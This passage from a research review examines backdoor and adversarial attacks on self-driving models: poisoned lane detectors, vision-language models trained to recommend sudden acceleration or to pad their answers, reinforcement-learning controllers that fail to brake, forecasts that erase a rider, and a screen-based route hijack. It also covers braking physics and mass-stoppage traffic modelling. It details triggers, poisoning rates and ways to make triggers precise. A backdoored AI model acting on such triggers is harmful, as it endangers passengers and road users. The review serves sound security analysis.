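A score just above 50% probably means that the trigger did nothing, not that the attack worked half the time. In another model, the blended picture scored 53% under every condition, including the one it was trained on. The cones, which had worked well in the earlier study, seem to have been useless once the sun or a shadow fell across the scene. The differences between the triggers are clearer in a second attack, which made the lanes vanish altogether. Averaged over the same conditions, the patch succeeded in 28% of cases, the cones in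 40% and the mud in 97%.

The mud trigger's advantage came mostly from variety in the poisoned examples. The researchers trained the mud backdoor with specks in many shapes and places and in simulated weather, but kept each of the other triggers in one place. When they used a fixed brown patch instead of the varied specks, the score under changes of position and angle fell from 93% to 71%. An attacker could presumably vary the appearance of a patch or a cone in the same way, so these results don't show that mud is a uniquely good trigger.

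This model's clean accuracy was 95.0% with the backdoor and 95.8% without it. Lowering the poisoning rate from 10% to 1% reduced the four models' average scores from 83–95% to 67–88%.

In their final experiment, Zhang and colleagues used a small indoor robot that followed a lane at 1 km/h. It left its lane in 90% to 95% of runs with mud stickers on the track, 75% to 85% with dirt on the lens, and 5% to 10% on a clean track. The tests excluded rain, high speeds and other traffic, so they are weak evidence about cars.

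The more conditions a trigger survives, the more likely something ordinary is to set it off, which is a problem for the attacker. A model with mud as its trigger, for example, would not get through testing if it lost its lane on every dirty road. Shuai and colleagues found a milder form of this problem. Their model left a rider in different clothes out of its prediction in 34% of cases, and a bicycle in the trigger's colour in 40%.

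#### Other vehicles as the trigger

Chen and colleagues tried to avoid the problems of light and angle by using the movement of other cars as the trigger. In one version, two cars passed the target car at the same time, one on each side. Cars are large, and a self-driving system has to track those nearby in any weather, so this kind of trigger ought to work in conditions where a patch fails. The attackers would have to drive close to the target and time their moves well, and the backdoor became less reliable with more complicated patterns.

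The researchers tested this only in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, with 10% of the training data poisoned. The simulator gave the model information about its surroundings directly instead of through camera images, so the experiment could not show whether the trigger would still work in rain or glare.

At first, similar manoeuvres, such as a single car overtaking, also set off the backdoor, and between 78% and 100% of those journeys failed. The researchers then added examples of similar traffic in which the model drove correctly, and the failure rate fell to at most 13%. An attacker who can add such counterexamples can make a trigger precise, but must poison more of the data.

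### Language models that describe the road

Some experimental driving systems include a vision-language model, which takes camera images and a question, such as whether it is safe to turn, and answers in words. Developers hope these models will handle unusual situations better. Researchers have planted backdoors in several of them using DriveLM, a dataset of questions and answers about recorded road scenes.

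Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, used faint reflections, like that of a bicycle in a shop window, as the trigger. They added the reflections to the pictures digitally. The poisoned answers were still correct, but each began with long, irrelevant text. This was meant to make a car react late if it waited for the end of the answer.

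With 10% of the training images poisoned, the attack succeeded in 0% to 46% of triggered trials, depending on the model, the reflected object and the added text. At 5% it hardly worked, and at 20% its success rate reached 71%. Raising the poisoning rate from 5% to 20% lowered the model's overall quality score only slightly, from about 58 to 55 out of 100. The results at 5%, 15% and 20% may be unreliable, because the paper reports identical figures for two different added texts, which is unlikely if the models were trained separately.

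The reflections did work on a second camera. A model trained on reflections in the front camera responded to 43% of them there and to 37% in the rear camera. Nobody tested them at different distances or in bad weather. A real reflection also depends on the positions of the sun, the glass and the car, so it is hard to see how an attacker would produce one on demand. One could appear by accident, though, because shop windows often reflect bicycles.

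The consequences depend on how the car uses the model's answers. In one example, answers averaged 229 words with the trigger and 177 without it. The extra length could delay braking if the car has to wait for the text, but designers have good reasons to keep emergency braking independent of a language model.

Wang and colleagues combined two triggers, graffiti on a wall and a question in a different language, such as Chinese instead of English. They used an image generator to add the graffiti to the recorded scenes. On the larger of two models, the attack succeeded in 75% of triggered trials at a poisoning rate of 2.5%, 95% at 5% and 100% at 10%. Results on the smaller model were nearly the same. Clean inputs almost never activated the backdoor.

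These high rates are all multiples of 5%, so each may come from only about 20 triggered trials. The paper's comparison also shows that the graffiti contributed little. On the larger model, averaged over the three poisoning rates, graffiti alone succeeded in 12% of trials, the change of language alone in 95%, and both together in 90%.

Distance, weather and viewing angle don't affect a text trigger like this, because no camera has to see it. But the attacker needs a way to choose or change the words that reach the model, which someone standing beside the road doesn't have. A passenger who speaks to the car might have one, and so might whoever controls the software that writes the questions. If passengers can question the model directly, one who happens to speak the trigger language could also set off the backdoor by accident.

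The evidence is mixed for Wang and colleagues' claim that the backdoor improved the model's answers to clean questions, an effect that would make it very hard to notice. They used several scores, including BLEU-1 and ROUGE-L, that compare the wording of each answer with a reference answer. On the smaller model, the average BLEU-1 score rose from 62.0 to 64.4, while the average ROUGE-L score fell from 72.0 to 70.1. Neither team connected its model to a car, and in both experiments the backdoor changed only the text the model produced.

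## Backdoors that make a driving model brake or accelerate

The backdoors in lane detection changed where a model placed the lane markings, and those in language models that describe the road changed what the models wrote. Four other experiments targeted the car's speed. One attacked a controller that sets the car's acceleration directly, and another attacked agents that do all the driving. The other two attacked a language model that advises the driving software and a model that forecasts what the road ahead will look like. These last two models have more software between them and the brakes, and any of those programs could weaken or ignore what it receives.

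### A speed controller that causes collisions and jams

Traffic can jam without an accident or a narrow stretch of road. When researchers asked a group of drivers to circle a track at the same steady speed, small differences between them soon grew into waves of stopping and starting. Later experiments showed that a single automated car could smooth out the waves. In *Stop-and-Go*, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) planted a backdoor in a controller trained to do this.

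The controller learned its task by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives a score called a reward, and adjusts its weights to earn more. At each step of the simulation the reward was

max(0, 1 − *D*/*v*) + max(0, 1 − *C*/*c*)

Here *v* is the desired speed, and *D* is the typical difference between the vehicles' speeds and *v*. *C* is the typical change in their speeds since the previous step, and *c* is the largest possible change. Both typical values are root mean squares over all the vehicles. Traffic that moves steadily at the desired speed earns the maximum of 2.

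The researchers ran the controller in SUMO, a traffic simulator, on a 230-metre ring road with 21 vehicles. A standard model of human driving controlled the other cars. The controller received its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the distance between them. It smoothed the traffic within about 50 seconds, after which all the cars drove at roughly 3.8 m/s (14 km/h).

In this threat model, the attacker supplies the controller and later drives directly in front of the car that uses it. The researchers retrained the clean controller on 80,000 ordinary examples and 800 poisoned ones. The trigger was a particular combination of the two cars' speeds and the distance between them, which the attacker could create by slowing down.

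In an "insurance attack", the backdoored car runs into the attacker's car, and the attacker claims compensation, because in many countries the driver behind is always at fault. In one run, the automated car was 2.2 metres behind the attacker and closing at about 1.8 m/s. The controller without the backdoor braked at almost 3 m/s² in this situation, but the backdoored one accelerated at 0.8 m/s², and the car hit the attacker's a second later. The researchers repeated the attack with 20 different starting conditions, and it caused a crash every time.

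The acceleration contributed little to the crash. If the car had held its speed, it would have hit the attacker's car about 0.2 seconds later. In a similar test with two lanes, the backdoored controller accelerated by only 0.09 m/s², and the cars still collided. The collisions happened mainly because the controller didn't brake, so a safeguard that detected only sudden acceleration would have missed the backdoor. The collision was also mild, with a speed difference of roughly 9 km/h in the first test, which suits a false insurance claim better than an attempt to injure someone.

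A second backdoor was meant to bring the jams back. When the attacker slowed slightly, the automated car braked at 2.1 m/s², where the controller without the backdoor would have accelerated gently. Five seconds later it accelerated again. Stop-and-go waves returned within half a minute, and some cars stopped completely. This braking is well below the 3.5 m/s² that ordinary cruise control may use even at higher speeds, so a limit on braking force would not have prevented the jam. The researchers illustrate this attack with one run and give no success rate.

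When nobody set off the trigger, the backdoored controller earned an average total reward of 468.2, compared with 469.2 for the one without a backdoor. The largest loss in any test was 1%. The comparison covers only three runs of 400 seconds each, so it gives little evidence of how often ordinary traffic would set off the backdoor by chance. Such accidents could be a problem for an attacker, because the researchers chose trigger values that occur in normal traffic so that the poisoned examples would not stand out in the training data.

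The ring-road simulation differs greatly from real driving. The cars moved at cycling speed, and the controller took exact speeds and distances from the simulator instead of estimating them with a radar. The paper also describes no separate automatic emergency braking (AEB). The UN rule requires AEB to work from 10 km/h, so it should have been active on a real car at this speed.

### Agents that brake when other cars pass

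Chen and colleagues used the movements of other cars as triggers to attack agents that control the steering as well as the pedals. The agents learned by offline reinforcement learning, which uses a fixed set of recorded drives and rewards instead of trial and error.

The attacker is a dishonest annotator who can change the training data but knows nothing about the training program. To plant the backdoor, the researchers added drives with staged traffic and changed the recorded actions and rewards. A labelling company would not normally have this much control over the data, because a real car logs its own steering and braking automatically.

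The researchers taught the agents two harmful actions, sudden braking and a sudden left turn. None of the backdoors made a car accelerate. The researchers measured an attack's success by the share of 100 simulated journeys in which the car did not reach its destination safely. By that measure, an attack would succeed if the car braked and stayed where it was, even if it hit nothing.

With braking as the action, every journey failed when two cars passed the target at the same time, on roads of all three difficulty levels. With two more complicated manoeuvres as triggers, 53% to 85% of journeys failed. Some of these failures may not have been due to the trigger, since agents without a backdoor failed 0% to 23% of the time, depending on the difficulty.

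The researchers compared five kinds of agent using the left turn, so the braking results seem to come from only one of them, COptiDICE. It was also the most vulnerable, failing every triggered journey. The other four failed between 31% and 92% of theirs. The lowest rate came from an agent that simply imitates recorded driving. On the hardest roads, this agent failed 31% of journeys with the trigger and 35% without it, although the trigger made the car stray much further from an honest agent's path.

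#### Training on near misses

At first, a single passing car could also trigger the backdoor, because the agent's view of the road is much the same whether one car passes or two. Nothing in the poisoned data trained the agent to require the second car.

The counterexamples that corrected this were traffic situations that resembled the trigger but did not quite match it. To find them, the researchers described the trigger in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "car A reaches this area between these two times, and so does car B". A program then scored how well simulated traffic fitted the description. The researchers took situations that clearly failed to fit, paired them with correct driving, and added as many of them as there were poisoned drives. The agent could then reduce its error only by learning to tell the trigger from situations that resembled it.

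The few failures that remained in near misses, at most 13% of journeys, may have nothing to do with the backdoor, because agents without one failed more often than that in ordinary driving on the harder roads. But when the researchers allowed near misses that resembled the trigger more closely, the success rate of the two strongest triggers on the easiest roads fell from 100% to about 90%.

The researchers wanted the backdoor to respond only when the passing cars were travelling at a particular speed, but it responded at any speed from 25 to 80 mph (40 to 129 km/h). Near misses at other speeds did not help.

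The researchers checked how often the triggers occur by chance by searching recordings of real American traffic from 2005 and 2006. Two cars passing at the same time made up 0.13% of all the passes they found, or about one in 770, and the other two patterns were rarer still. They conclude that the triggers are uncommon enough to stay hidden, which may be true during testing. But a commuter overtaken by 50 cars a day would meet the two-car trigger roughly every two weeks, and a fleet of 10,000 such cars would meet it about 650 times a day. If the backdoor worked as reliably on the road as in the simulator, the manufacturer would have many complaints within days.

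Sudden braking was also easier to remove from the training data than the left turn. When the researchers smoothed out abrupt changes in the recorded actions before training, failures with the braking backdoor fell from 100% to between 21% and 31%, but the left-turn backdoor still caused every journey to fail.

They imitated fog by deleting 5% of the simulated distance readings, and rain by reducing tyre grip. COptiDICE still failed 89% to 100% of triggered journeys, this time with the left turn. But these changes are much simpler than what spray or glare does to a real sensor.

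### A language model that recommends speeding up

In some experimental cars, a vision-language model recommends a manoeuvre, and conventional planning software converts it into steering and pedal commands. *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (Ni, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes backdoors, called BadVLMDriver, planted in two general-purpose vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4.

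In this scenario, the attacker is an outside company that supplies the model and controls its training. The triggers were everyday objects: a traffic cone, a balloon, a football, a rose and a fire hydrant. When one of them was in the picture, the model was supposed to recommend either "brake suddenly" or "accelerate suddenly". An attacker could choose a combination that puts an obvious victim in danger, such as making the car speed up when it sees a child holding a balloon.

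The researchers started with 3,000 front-camera images from nuScenes. They added the objects with an image-editing program, rewrote the answers with a language model, and trained the driving model on each altered image together with its original. When trained without the originals, the model recommended the harmful action for almost every image, whether or not the object was there. The originals served the same purpose as Chen's near misses, which was to limit the harmful behaviour to inputs containing the trigger.

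On 1,000 other nuScenes images, edited in the same way, the attack success rate was between 57% and 90%, depending on the model, object and action. Braking and acceleration worked about equally well. Because the same program edited the training and test images, the models could have learned to recognise traces of the editing instead of the object itself. The researchers therefore also tested LLaVA-1.5 on real photographs that they took themselves or found online. The success rate was between 65% and 92%. For a person holding a red balloon, the model recommended sudden acceleration in 92 of 100 photographs. The backdoor thus responds to real objects at various distances and in various settings, though it sometimes failed in cluttered scenes, such as one with many bicycles.

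The model's clean performance is harder to judge. The backdoored versions of LLaVA-1.5 scored within half a percentage point of the original on two standard tests of questions about pictures, but those tests are not about driving. On ordinary road images, a more relevant test, the model recommended the harmful action between 0% and 3.7% of the time.

Even a rate near the bottom of that range would be high for a car. With the balloon as the trigger, LLaVA-1.5 wrongly recommended sudden acceleration for 1.1% of ordinary images. If a car used the model once a second and each answer were independent, it would get this wrong recommendation about every 90 seconds. But consecutive images are similar, so the mistakes would probably come in clusters with longer gaps between them. MiniGPT-4 made no such mistake in 1,000 images with three of the five objects as triggers. That is much better for an attacker,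 but a test on 1,000 images could still miss an error that occurs every six minutes or so.

A buyer can also weaken the backdoor without knowing the trigger. When the researchers retrained LLaVA-1.5 on 3,000 clean images from the rear camera, the football backdoor almost stopped working. They doubt that carmakers would do this, because it takes about as much work as adapting a backdoor-free model, but a carmaker that adapts the model to its own cars might do that work anyway.

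No car received any of these recommendations. The experiment showed that the model would write "accelerate suddenly", but did not test how planning software would respond to that output with a pedestrian in the way.

### A forecast with the rider missing

BadDreamer, the attack by Shuai and colleagues, erases a delivery rider from a video model's forecast. That forecast also goes to a second model, which plans the car's path.

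The attacker can add poisoned clips to the data used to fine-tune the video model, but cannot touch the planning model, its training data or the software in the car. The researchers trained the planning model only on unpoisoned records of how cars had driven, so it learned nothing false about riders. It could still make mistakes because it relied on the video model's predictions.

In one of their examples of how the error reaches the car's path, a rider coming towards the car appears in four consecutive images from the front camera. The video model converts the images into a sequence of numbers and predicts how the sequence continues. A clean model keeps the rider in its prediction, but the trigger makes the poisoned model predict four images of an empty road.

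The planning model's input is not the four images themselves but the video model's internal representation of the future, a set of numbers that encodes the same forecast. From this it calculates waypoints, the positions the car should reach over the next moments. The waypoints curve left around the rider when the forecast is clean, but run straight ahead towards the rider's actual position when it is poisoned.

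The researchers counted the attack on the forecast as successful if the rider was missing from all four predicted images. They counted the attack on the action as successful if the planned path continued forward when the car should have slowed, yielded or stopped. A clip had to meet both conditions to count toward the joint figure. The table gives results for clips in which the rider was visible in all four input images.

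| Share of fine-tuning clips poisoned | Rider missing from forecast | Unsafe path | Both in the same clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| 2.5% | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% |
| 5% | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |

At 5%, about 93% of the forecasts without the rider led to an unsafe path (86.2 divided by 92.5). Even when the poisoned model kept the rider in its forecast, the path was unsafe in about 55% of cases, compared with 6% for the model trained on clean clips. The poisoning may therefore have damaged the internal representation even where the predicted images looked right, and someone who checked only the images would miss such damage. However, the 55% figure is based on very few cases, because the poisoned model rarely kept the rider.

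The number of trials behind the main figures is also unclear. The paper's appendix lists 28 triggered validation clips for the 5% setting, but no whole number of clips out of 28 gives 92.5%.

The joint success rate fell to 64.8% when the rider was visible in only some of the input images. This lower figure is probably the better guide to real streets, where parked cars and other traffic often hide a rider for a moment. In ordinary scenes, the planned paths were about as accurate as before, and slightly better by the researchers' measure.

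Like the controller on the ring road, the car in this attack keeps going when it should brake or swerve, but the attack doesn't command acceleration. The test for an unsafe path was also fairly loose. It counted any path that ended at least 1.0 further forward, presumably in metres, and a car already braking hard could easily travel that far. But under the same test, the model trained on clean clips produced unsafe paths much less often, so the large difference is still good evidence that the backdoor changed the plan.

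The researchers used recorded clips and did not measure collisions. In a recording, the model's plan does not affect the next image. In a moving car, the rider would look larger as the car approached, and the model would make many new forecasts before impact. It might erase the rider from every forecast, or it might recover in time to brake. The researchers also tested only one trigger, one pair of models and a single camera. Many cars also have radar, which could detect the rider independently.

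### Aims other than a crash

An attacker may want something other than a collision, such as the jam on the ring road. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an attack meant to take a self-driving car and its passenger to a place the attacker has chosen.

Their attack is not a backdoor, because it works on a car already in operation and does not alter the driving model's training. The attacker drives in front of the target with a screen on the back of their own car. The screen shows adversarial examples, in this case patterns the researchers computed in advance to make the target's driving model steer slightly left or right. A rear-facing camera captures how the target responds, and a program changes the pattern when the target drifts from the attacker's route.

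In the driving simulator CARLA, two different driving models each followed the attacker to the chosen destination on 34 of 39 routes. The attack worked less often on longer routes, because the target tried to return to its own route at every junction. The attacker also needs a copy of the target's driving model or a similar model.

Sun and colleagues counted hard braking, defined as deceleration of more than 3 m/s², only to check whether a passenger would notice anything odd. The hijacked cars averaged 43.6 instances, compared with 97.5 when the same cars drove the same routes normally, so this is not a braking attack. The attacker's car kept a steady distance ahead, which gave the target less reason to brake. The counts are so high that they are probably of simulation steps, not separate stops.

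Repeated hard braking could instead frighten passengers away from a robotaxi company, support a ransom demand, or cause the cars behind to hit the target. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work in which harmless-looking road conditions made cautious planning software stop and stay stopped, again without a backdoor. Among the backdoor experiments, Chen's comes closest because it showed abrupt braking on a signal, but it tested whether a journey failed, not whether someone could make the same car brake repeatedly.

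Cars already brake for no reason at times, which would give some cover to an attacker using a backdoor. Tesla's faulty 2021 update caused such braking, and customers could not tell from the driver's seat whether the cause was a mistake or sabotage. But Tesla began withdrawing the update within a day because so many cars were affected. Each time a backdoor was activated, there would also be another recording with the trigger in it, and investigators could look for what the recordings had in common. An attacker who used a backdoor only once would leave them much less to compare.

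### How close the tests came to a real car

| Experiment | Where the model ran | Action | Result with the attack | Result for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2020 | Traffic simulator, about 14 km/h | Accelerates instead of braking | Crash in 20 of 20 runs | Honest controller braked in time in the run shown |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | Driving simulator | Brakes suddenly | 53% to 100% of journeys failed | 0% to 23% with an honest agent |
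| Ni and colleagues, 2024 | Real photographs | Recommends sudden braking or acceleration | 65% to 92% of photographs | 0.3% to 3.7% of ordinary road images |
| Shuai and colleagues, 2026 | Recorded video with an inserted rider | Continues when it should brake | 86.2% of clips, forecast and path both wrong | 12.5% with a clean model |
| Sun and colleagues, 2026 (no backdoor) | Driving simulator | Follows the attacker's route | 34 of 39 routes | Not applicable |

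The success rates in the table measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the attacks. Causing a crash is a much stronger result than getting a model to write a sentence that recommends one.

In the two simulator experiments with backdoors, the model's commands moved the car and changed what it encountered next, so the harm could build up or the model could recover. But both simulators gave the model clean numerical data about the surrounding traffic, so it did not have to perceive the traffic itself, which is the hardest part of driving and the part most likely to make a trigger fail. The photographs and video show real streets, with real light and clutter, but the model's answer had no effect on the next image.

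Sun and colleagues also ran a physical test indoors, using a small model car and a phone as the attacker's screen. The driving program was supposed to keep the car going straight. In one room, its steering averaged 20.5 degrees to the left when the phone showed the pattern for a left turn, and 13.1 degrees to the right when it showed the pattern for a right turn. The researchers did not measure braking or acceleration, and a test on a model car with a single camera is limited evidence of how a two-tonne vehicle would behave at road speed.

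Han and colleagues used a backdoor in lane detection to make a small physical vehicle leave the road, but that backdoor affected steering. None of the four experiments on speed had a backdoored model brake or accelerate a physical vehicle, even a toy one. A fairly ordinary test could fill this gap, with a backdoored model driving a car on a closed track, a physical trigger, and a soft dummy in place of the rider.

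Such a test would still reveal little about cars on sale unless it included the rest of their equipment. None of the four groups attacked a carmaker's own model or got poisoned data into a carmaker's training process. They also left out the other sensors and the independent limits that a production car may place on a model's commands. A separate emergency-braking system, for example, could supply the braking that the ring-road controller and BadDreamer omitted, but it could not cancel the unwanted braking that Chen's agents added.

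## What sudden braking or acceleration does to traffic

Estimating what a malicious command to brake or accelerate would do on the road requires simple mechanics, records of cars that braked by mistake, and simulations of many cars stopping at once.

### When one car brakes

Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) on a dry motorway when the first brakes at 9 m/s², about as hard as its tyres allow. The second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², a little short of the limit.

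- The first car stops in 30² / (2 × 9) = 50 m.
- The second car covers 30 × 1.5 = 45 m before its driver reacts and 30² / (2 × 7) = 64.3 m while braking, which makes 109.3 m.
- To avoid a collision, the second car therefore needs a gap of at least 109.3 − 50 = 59.3 m.

With a two-second gap (60 m), the second car stops with less than a metre to spare. With a 1.5-second gap (45 m), the first car comes to rest 95 m ahead of where the second car was when the braking began. The second driver uses up 45 m of that before reacting, which leaves 50 m for braking:

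*v*² = 30² − 2 × 7 × 50 = 200

The second car therefore hits the first at about 14 m/s (51 km/h), nearly four seconds after the braking began. A slow reaction can be as dangerous as a short gap. Even with the two-second gap, the cars collide at 14 m/s if the second driver takes two seconds to react, and at 20 m/s (73 km/h) if the driver takes 2.5 seconds.

The next table repeats the calculation for slippery roads. It assumes that each car loses half its grip on a very wet road and three quarters of it on packed snow. These are round numbers for illustration, not measurements.

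| Road | Braking, first and second car | Gap needed | Speed difference at impact, 1.5-second gap | Speed difference at impact, 2-second gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 9 and 7 m/s² | 2.0 s (59 m) | 14 m/s | No collision |
| Half the grip | 4.5 and 3.5 m/s² | 2.5 s (74 m) | 11 m/s | 10 m/s |
| A quarter of the grip | 2.25 and 1.75 m/s² | 3.4 s (102 m) | 7 m/s | 8 m/s |

On a slippery road, the second driver needs a longer gap, but the cars collide less violently, because poor grip also limits how hard an attacker can make the first car brake. The calculation leaves out skidding and the cars further back.

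How long the braking lasts matters as much as how hard it is. If the first car brakes at 9 m/s² for only one second and then continues at its lower speed, the second car loses about 15 m of its gap and doesn't hit anything, even with the 1.5-second gap. If the first car brakes to a stop at 3.5 m/s², the limit for cruise control at higher speeds, the second loses only about 8 m. An attacker would need hard, sustained braking to cause a collision between attentive drivers at ordinary distances.

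### When one car accelerates

If a car travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) accelerates at 3 m/s² for two seconds, it reaches 31 m/s (112 km/h). Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so the car now has 54% more (31² / 25² = 1.54). Braking at 7 m/s², it needs 69 m to stop instead of 45 m.

On an open road, this surge leaves more time to react than sudden braking does. If the car ahead is two seconds away and still doing 25 m/s, the surge shortens the gap from 50 m to 44 m, and the driver then has about seven more seconds to slow down before hitting it. If the acceleration continues and the driver does nothing, the cars collide 5.8 seconds after it began, with a speed difference of 17 m/s (62 km/h).

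The driver has much less time in a queue or at a crossing. A stationary car that accelerates at 3 m/s² covers 6 m in two seconds and reaches 22 km/h. A driver who brakes hard after 1.5 seconds stops about a metre short of someone standing 6 m ahead, but one who takes two seconds hits them.

### Brakes against a full throttle

Both calculations assume that the brakes can overcome the engine. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, tested this after owners complained that their Toyotas had sped up by themselves. Its *Vehicle Characterization and Performance Study of Toyota Camrys* (2011) covers 20 cars from the model years 2001 to 2009, including nine that NHTSA bought from owners who had complained. Technicians drove each car at about 70 mph, opened the throttle fully and used a pneumatic ram to press the brake pedal with a set force. They measured the stopping distance from 65 mph (105 km/h).

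When the brake booster worked normally, all 20 cars stopped or nearly stopped with at most 112 pounds of force on the pedal (about 500 newtons), the most a driver can be expected to apply under American brake rules. With 50 pounds on the pedal, one 2007 Camry stopped in 61 m with the throttle closed and 88 m with it fully open.

The results were much worse without the booster. These boosters use vacuum from the engine, and an engine at full throttle doesn't replenish it. If a driver pumped the pedal more than once, the booster lost some or all of its vacuum and gave less help or none. With 50 pounds on the pedal again but no vacuum, the same Camry needed 339 m to stop with the throttle closed. With the throttle open it gained speed, and the technicians stopped the test.

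Toyota had reprogrammed five of the cars so that the brake pedal overrode the accelerator. In one test, the software closed the throttle about 0.4 seconds after the ram pressed the brake, although the accelerator was still fully down. The override did not work if the driver pressed the brake before the accelerator. It protects against a trapped accelerator pedal, but malicious code in the unit that runs it could disable it.

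*Can a “runaway Toyota” be stopped with the brakes?*, a page from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an advocacy group, reports a similar result from *Car and Driver* magazine. A 268-horsepower Camry at full throttle stopped from 70 mph in 190 feet (58 m), only 16 feet more than with the throttle closed. From 100 mph, it needed 88 feet (27 m) more.

A rough calculation shows why the brakes could overcome the engine. At 30 m/s, the Camry's 268-horsepower (200-kilowatt) engine can push the car with a force of at most 200,000 / 30 = 6,700 newtons. Slowing a 1.6-tonne car at 9 m/s² takes about 14,400 newtons. The most powerful electric cars have more than twice the Camry's power, so the margin would be smaller, and the Camry tests don't show how they would behave. Their brake assistance also doesn't come from engine vacuum, so pumping the pedal should be less of a problem.

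#### NASA's search for an electronic cause

The regulator also asked NASA to find out whether a fault in Toyota's electronics could open the throttle. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, NASA's engineers examined the circuits and more than 280,000 lines of code, and exposed cars to electromagnetic radiation. Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood said there was "no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas". By then Toyota had recalled nearly 8 million vehicles in the United States because floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal or the pedal itself could stick.

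LaHood's wording is stronger than NASA's search can support, because failing to find a fault doesn't prove that none exists. The engineers were also looking for accidental faults, not for a function disguised as ordinary code, like Volkswagen's defeat device.

### Cars that brake by mistake

The technicians in the Camry tests knew what would happen. The best evidence about drivers taken by surprise comes from cars whose assistance systems braked for no apparent reason.

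The largest of these inquiries lasted more than four years and covered about 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022 (NHTSA, 2026). NHTSA counted about 25,900 reports of sudden slowing while cruise control or automated steering was on. Typically, the car lost 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) within one to three seconds at highway speed, often on a sunny day with shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to cancel the braking. None of the cars stopped completely or left its lane, and NHTSA identified no collisions.

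That fits the arithmetic, since even the hardest braking in this range, a loss of 20 mph in one second, is almost the same as the one-second burst that shortens a following car's gap by about 15 m. The regulator closed the inquiry in June 2026, citing the low hazard and a fall in reports to three so far that year. It added that this did not mean it had found the cars free of safety defects.

Honda's cars had a worse record. Carrier Management (2024) reports that an inquiry into around 3 million Hondas had collected 2,876 complaints about automatic emergency braking, which NHTSA treats as separate from the Tesla problem, with 47 crashes and 93 incidents involving injury. NHTSA says only that these "may relate" to false braking. There were more injury incidents than crashes, so some people must have reported an injury without a collision.

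Honda told the regulator that some customers may not have understood the system or its limits. Many owners said that dealers couldn't reproduce the braking or had told them it was normal. In a statement carried by the Miami Herald (2026), Honda welcomed a jury's decision in a lawsuit over the braking and said the trial evidence had shown that the allegations did not match how the system commonly performs. Three months later, Honda's *Product Update* (2026) announced new emergency-braking software for many of the same Accords and CR-Vs, to address a condition that may affect how the system works.

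Robotaxi data give a better estimate of how often hard braking leads to a crash, because the companies record hard braking automatically. NHTSA (2024) analysed 7,632 hard-braking events in a fleet of 1,194 vehicles run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The vehicles contributed to 10 crashes, or about one for every 760 events. But Cruise's count includes all hard braking, even when it was justified, so the rate for needless braking alone could be higher or lower.

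| Vehicles | Number | Reports or events | Crashes | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Y | 695,000 | About 25,900 reports | None identified | None identified |
| Honda CR-V and Accord | About 3 million | 2,876 complaints | 47, possibly related | 93 incidents, possibly related |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 295,125 | 475 reports | 3 alleged | 8 people, alleged |
| Cruise robotaxis | 1,194 | 7,632 hard-braking events | 10 | 4 |
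| Zoox robotaxis | 258 | Not stated | 2 | Motorcyclists in both crashes |

The figures for the Insight and Passport come from a separate NHTSA inquiry, and those for Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox from Claims Journal (2025).

Tesla's sample is by far the largest, and it suggests that drivers cope well with a brief slowdown that they can cancel. The gap between Tesla and Honda probably reflects Honda's harder braking, but it may also reflect which incidents were reported. Tesla supplied nearly all of its reports from its own records, which probably include many minor annoyances, whereas Honda owners might have complained only after something serious happened.

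Most of the people hurt in the robotaxi crashes were outside the car. All four injuries in the Cruise crashes involved a vulnerable road user, a category that includes pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Both Zoox crashes were rear-end collisions that injured a motorcyclist. Six crashes are too few to calculate a risk, but riders have no seat belt or crumple zone, so a collision that only dents a car can still injure them.

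Accidental braking is likely to be less dangerous than an attack. It happens at random, usually with nobody close behind, and the driver can often cancel it. An attacker could wait until a lorry is close behind, and might also have disabled the accelerator. In *How to hack a self-driving car* (Ornes, 2020), Simon Parkinson of the University of Huddersfield says that most owners don't understand their car's automated functions well enough to recognise when something has gone wrong.

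### Many cars at once

A fault in one car usually affects only the few vehicles behind it, but someone who controlled a manufacturer's server or its updates could stop thousands of cars at once.

*Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, 2019) modelled the effect of sudden stops on traffic in Manhattan. In its simulations of a three-lane road, drivers kept a safe distance and changed lanes to get past obstacles, until randomly chosen cars stopped suddenly. In about 85% of the simulations, all traffic on the road stopped.

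An ordinary breakdown causes a jam that builds up gradually as cars queue to get past. In these simulations the road closed at once, because stopped cars happened to be side by side in every lane, too close together for anyone to weave between them. Physicists call this percolation. It depends only on where the stopped cars are, so the researchers could replace the simulation with a formula. For a road with *n* lanes and *N* disabled cars in each lane, the probability of a complete blockage is

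*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*^(*n*−1))^(*N*^*n*), with *p* = (*s*/*L*)(2 − *s*/*L*)

*L* is the length of the road, and *s* is 14 m, the shortest distance between two stopped cars in neighbouring lanes that still lets a third car through. The number *p* is the chance that two cars stopped at random positions, one in each lane, block both lanes.

On one kilometre of a two-lane road, *p* is about 0.028. With six disabled cars in each lane, there are 36 pairs, and the probability that at least one blocks the road is 1 − 0.972³⁶, or about 64%, which Vivek and colleagues round to 60%. Adding a third lane with the same density of disabled cars reduces the probability to about 15%. On a single-lane road, one disabled car is enough to block traffic. The formula also worked when the researchers picked cars from recordings of American traffic. This confirms that its geometry is realistic, but not that an attack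 would unfold this way.

They then marked each road on a street map of Manhattan as open or blocked, according to its probability of being blocked. With fewer than about 10 disabled cars per kilometre of lane, only small areas were cut off. At about 13, or one car every 77 m in each lane, the network broke into separate pieces, and access to hospitals and fire stations fell sharply. Above 20, almost every road was blocked.

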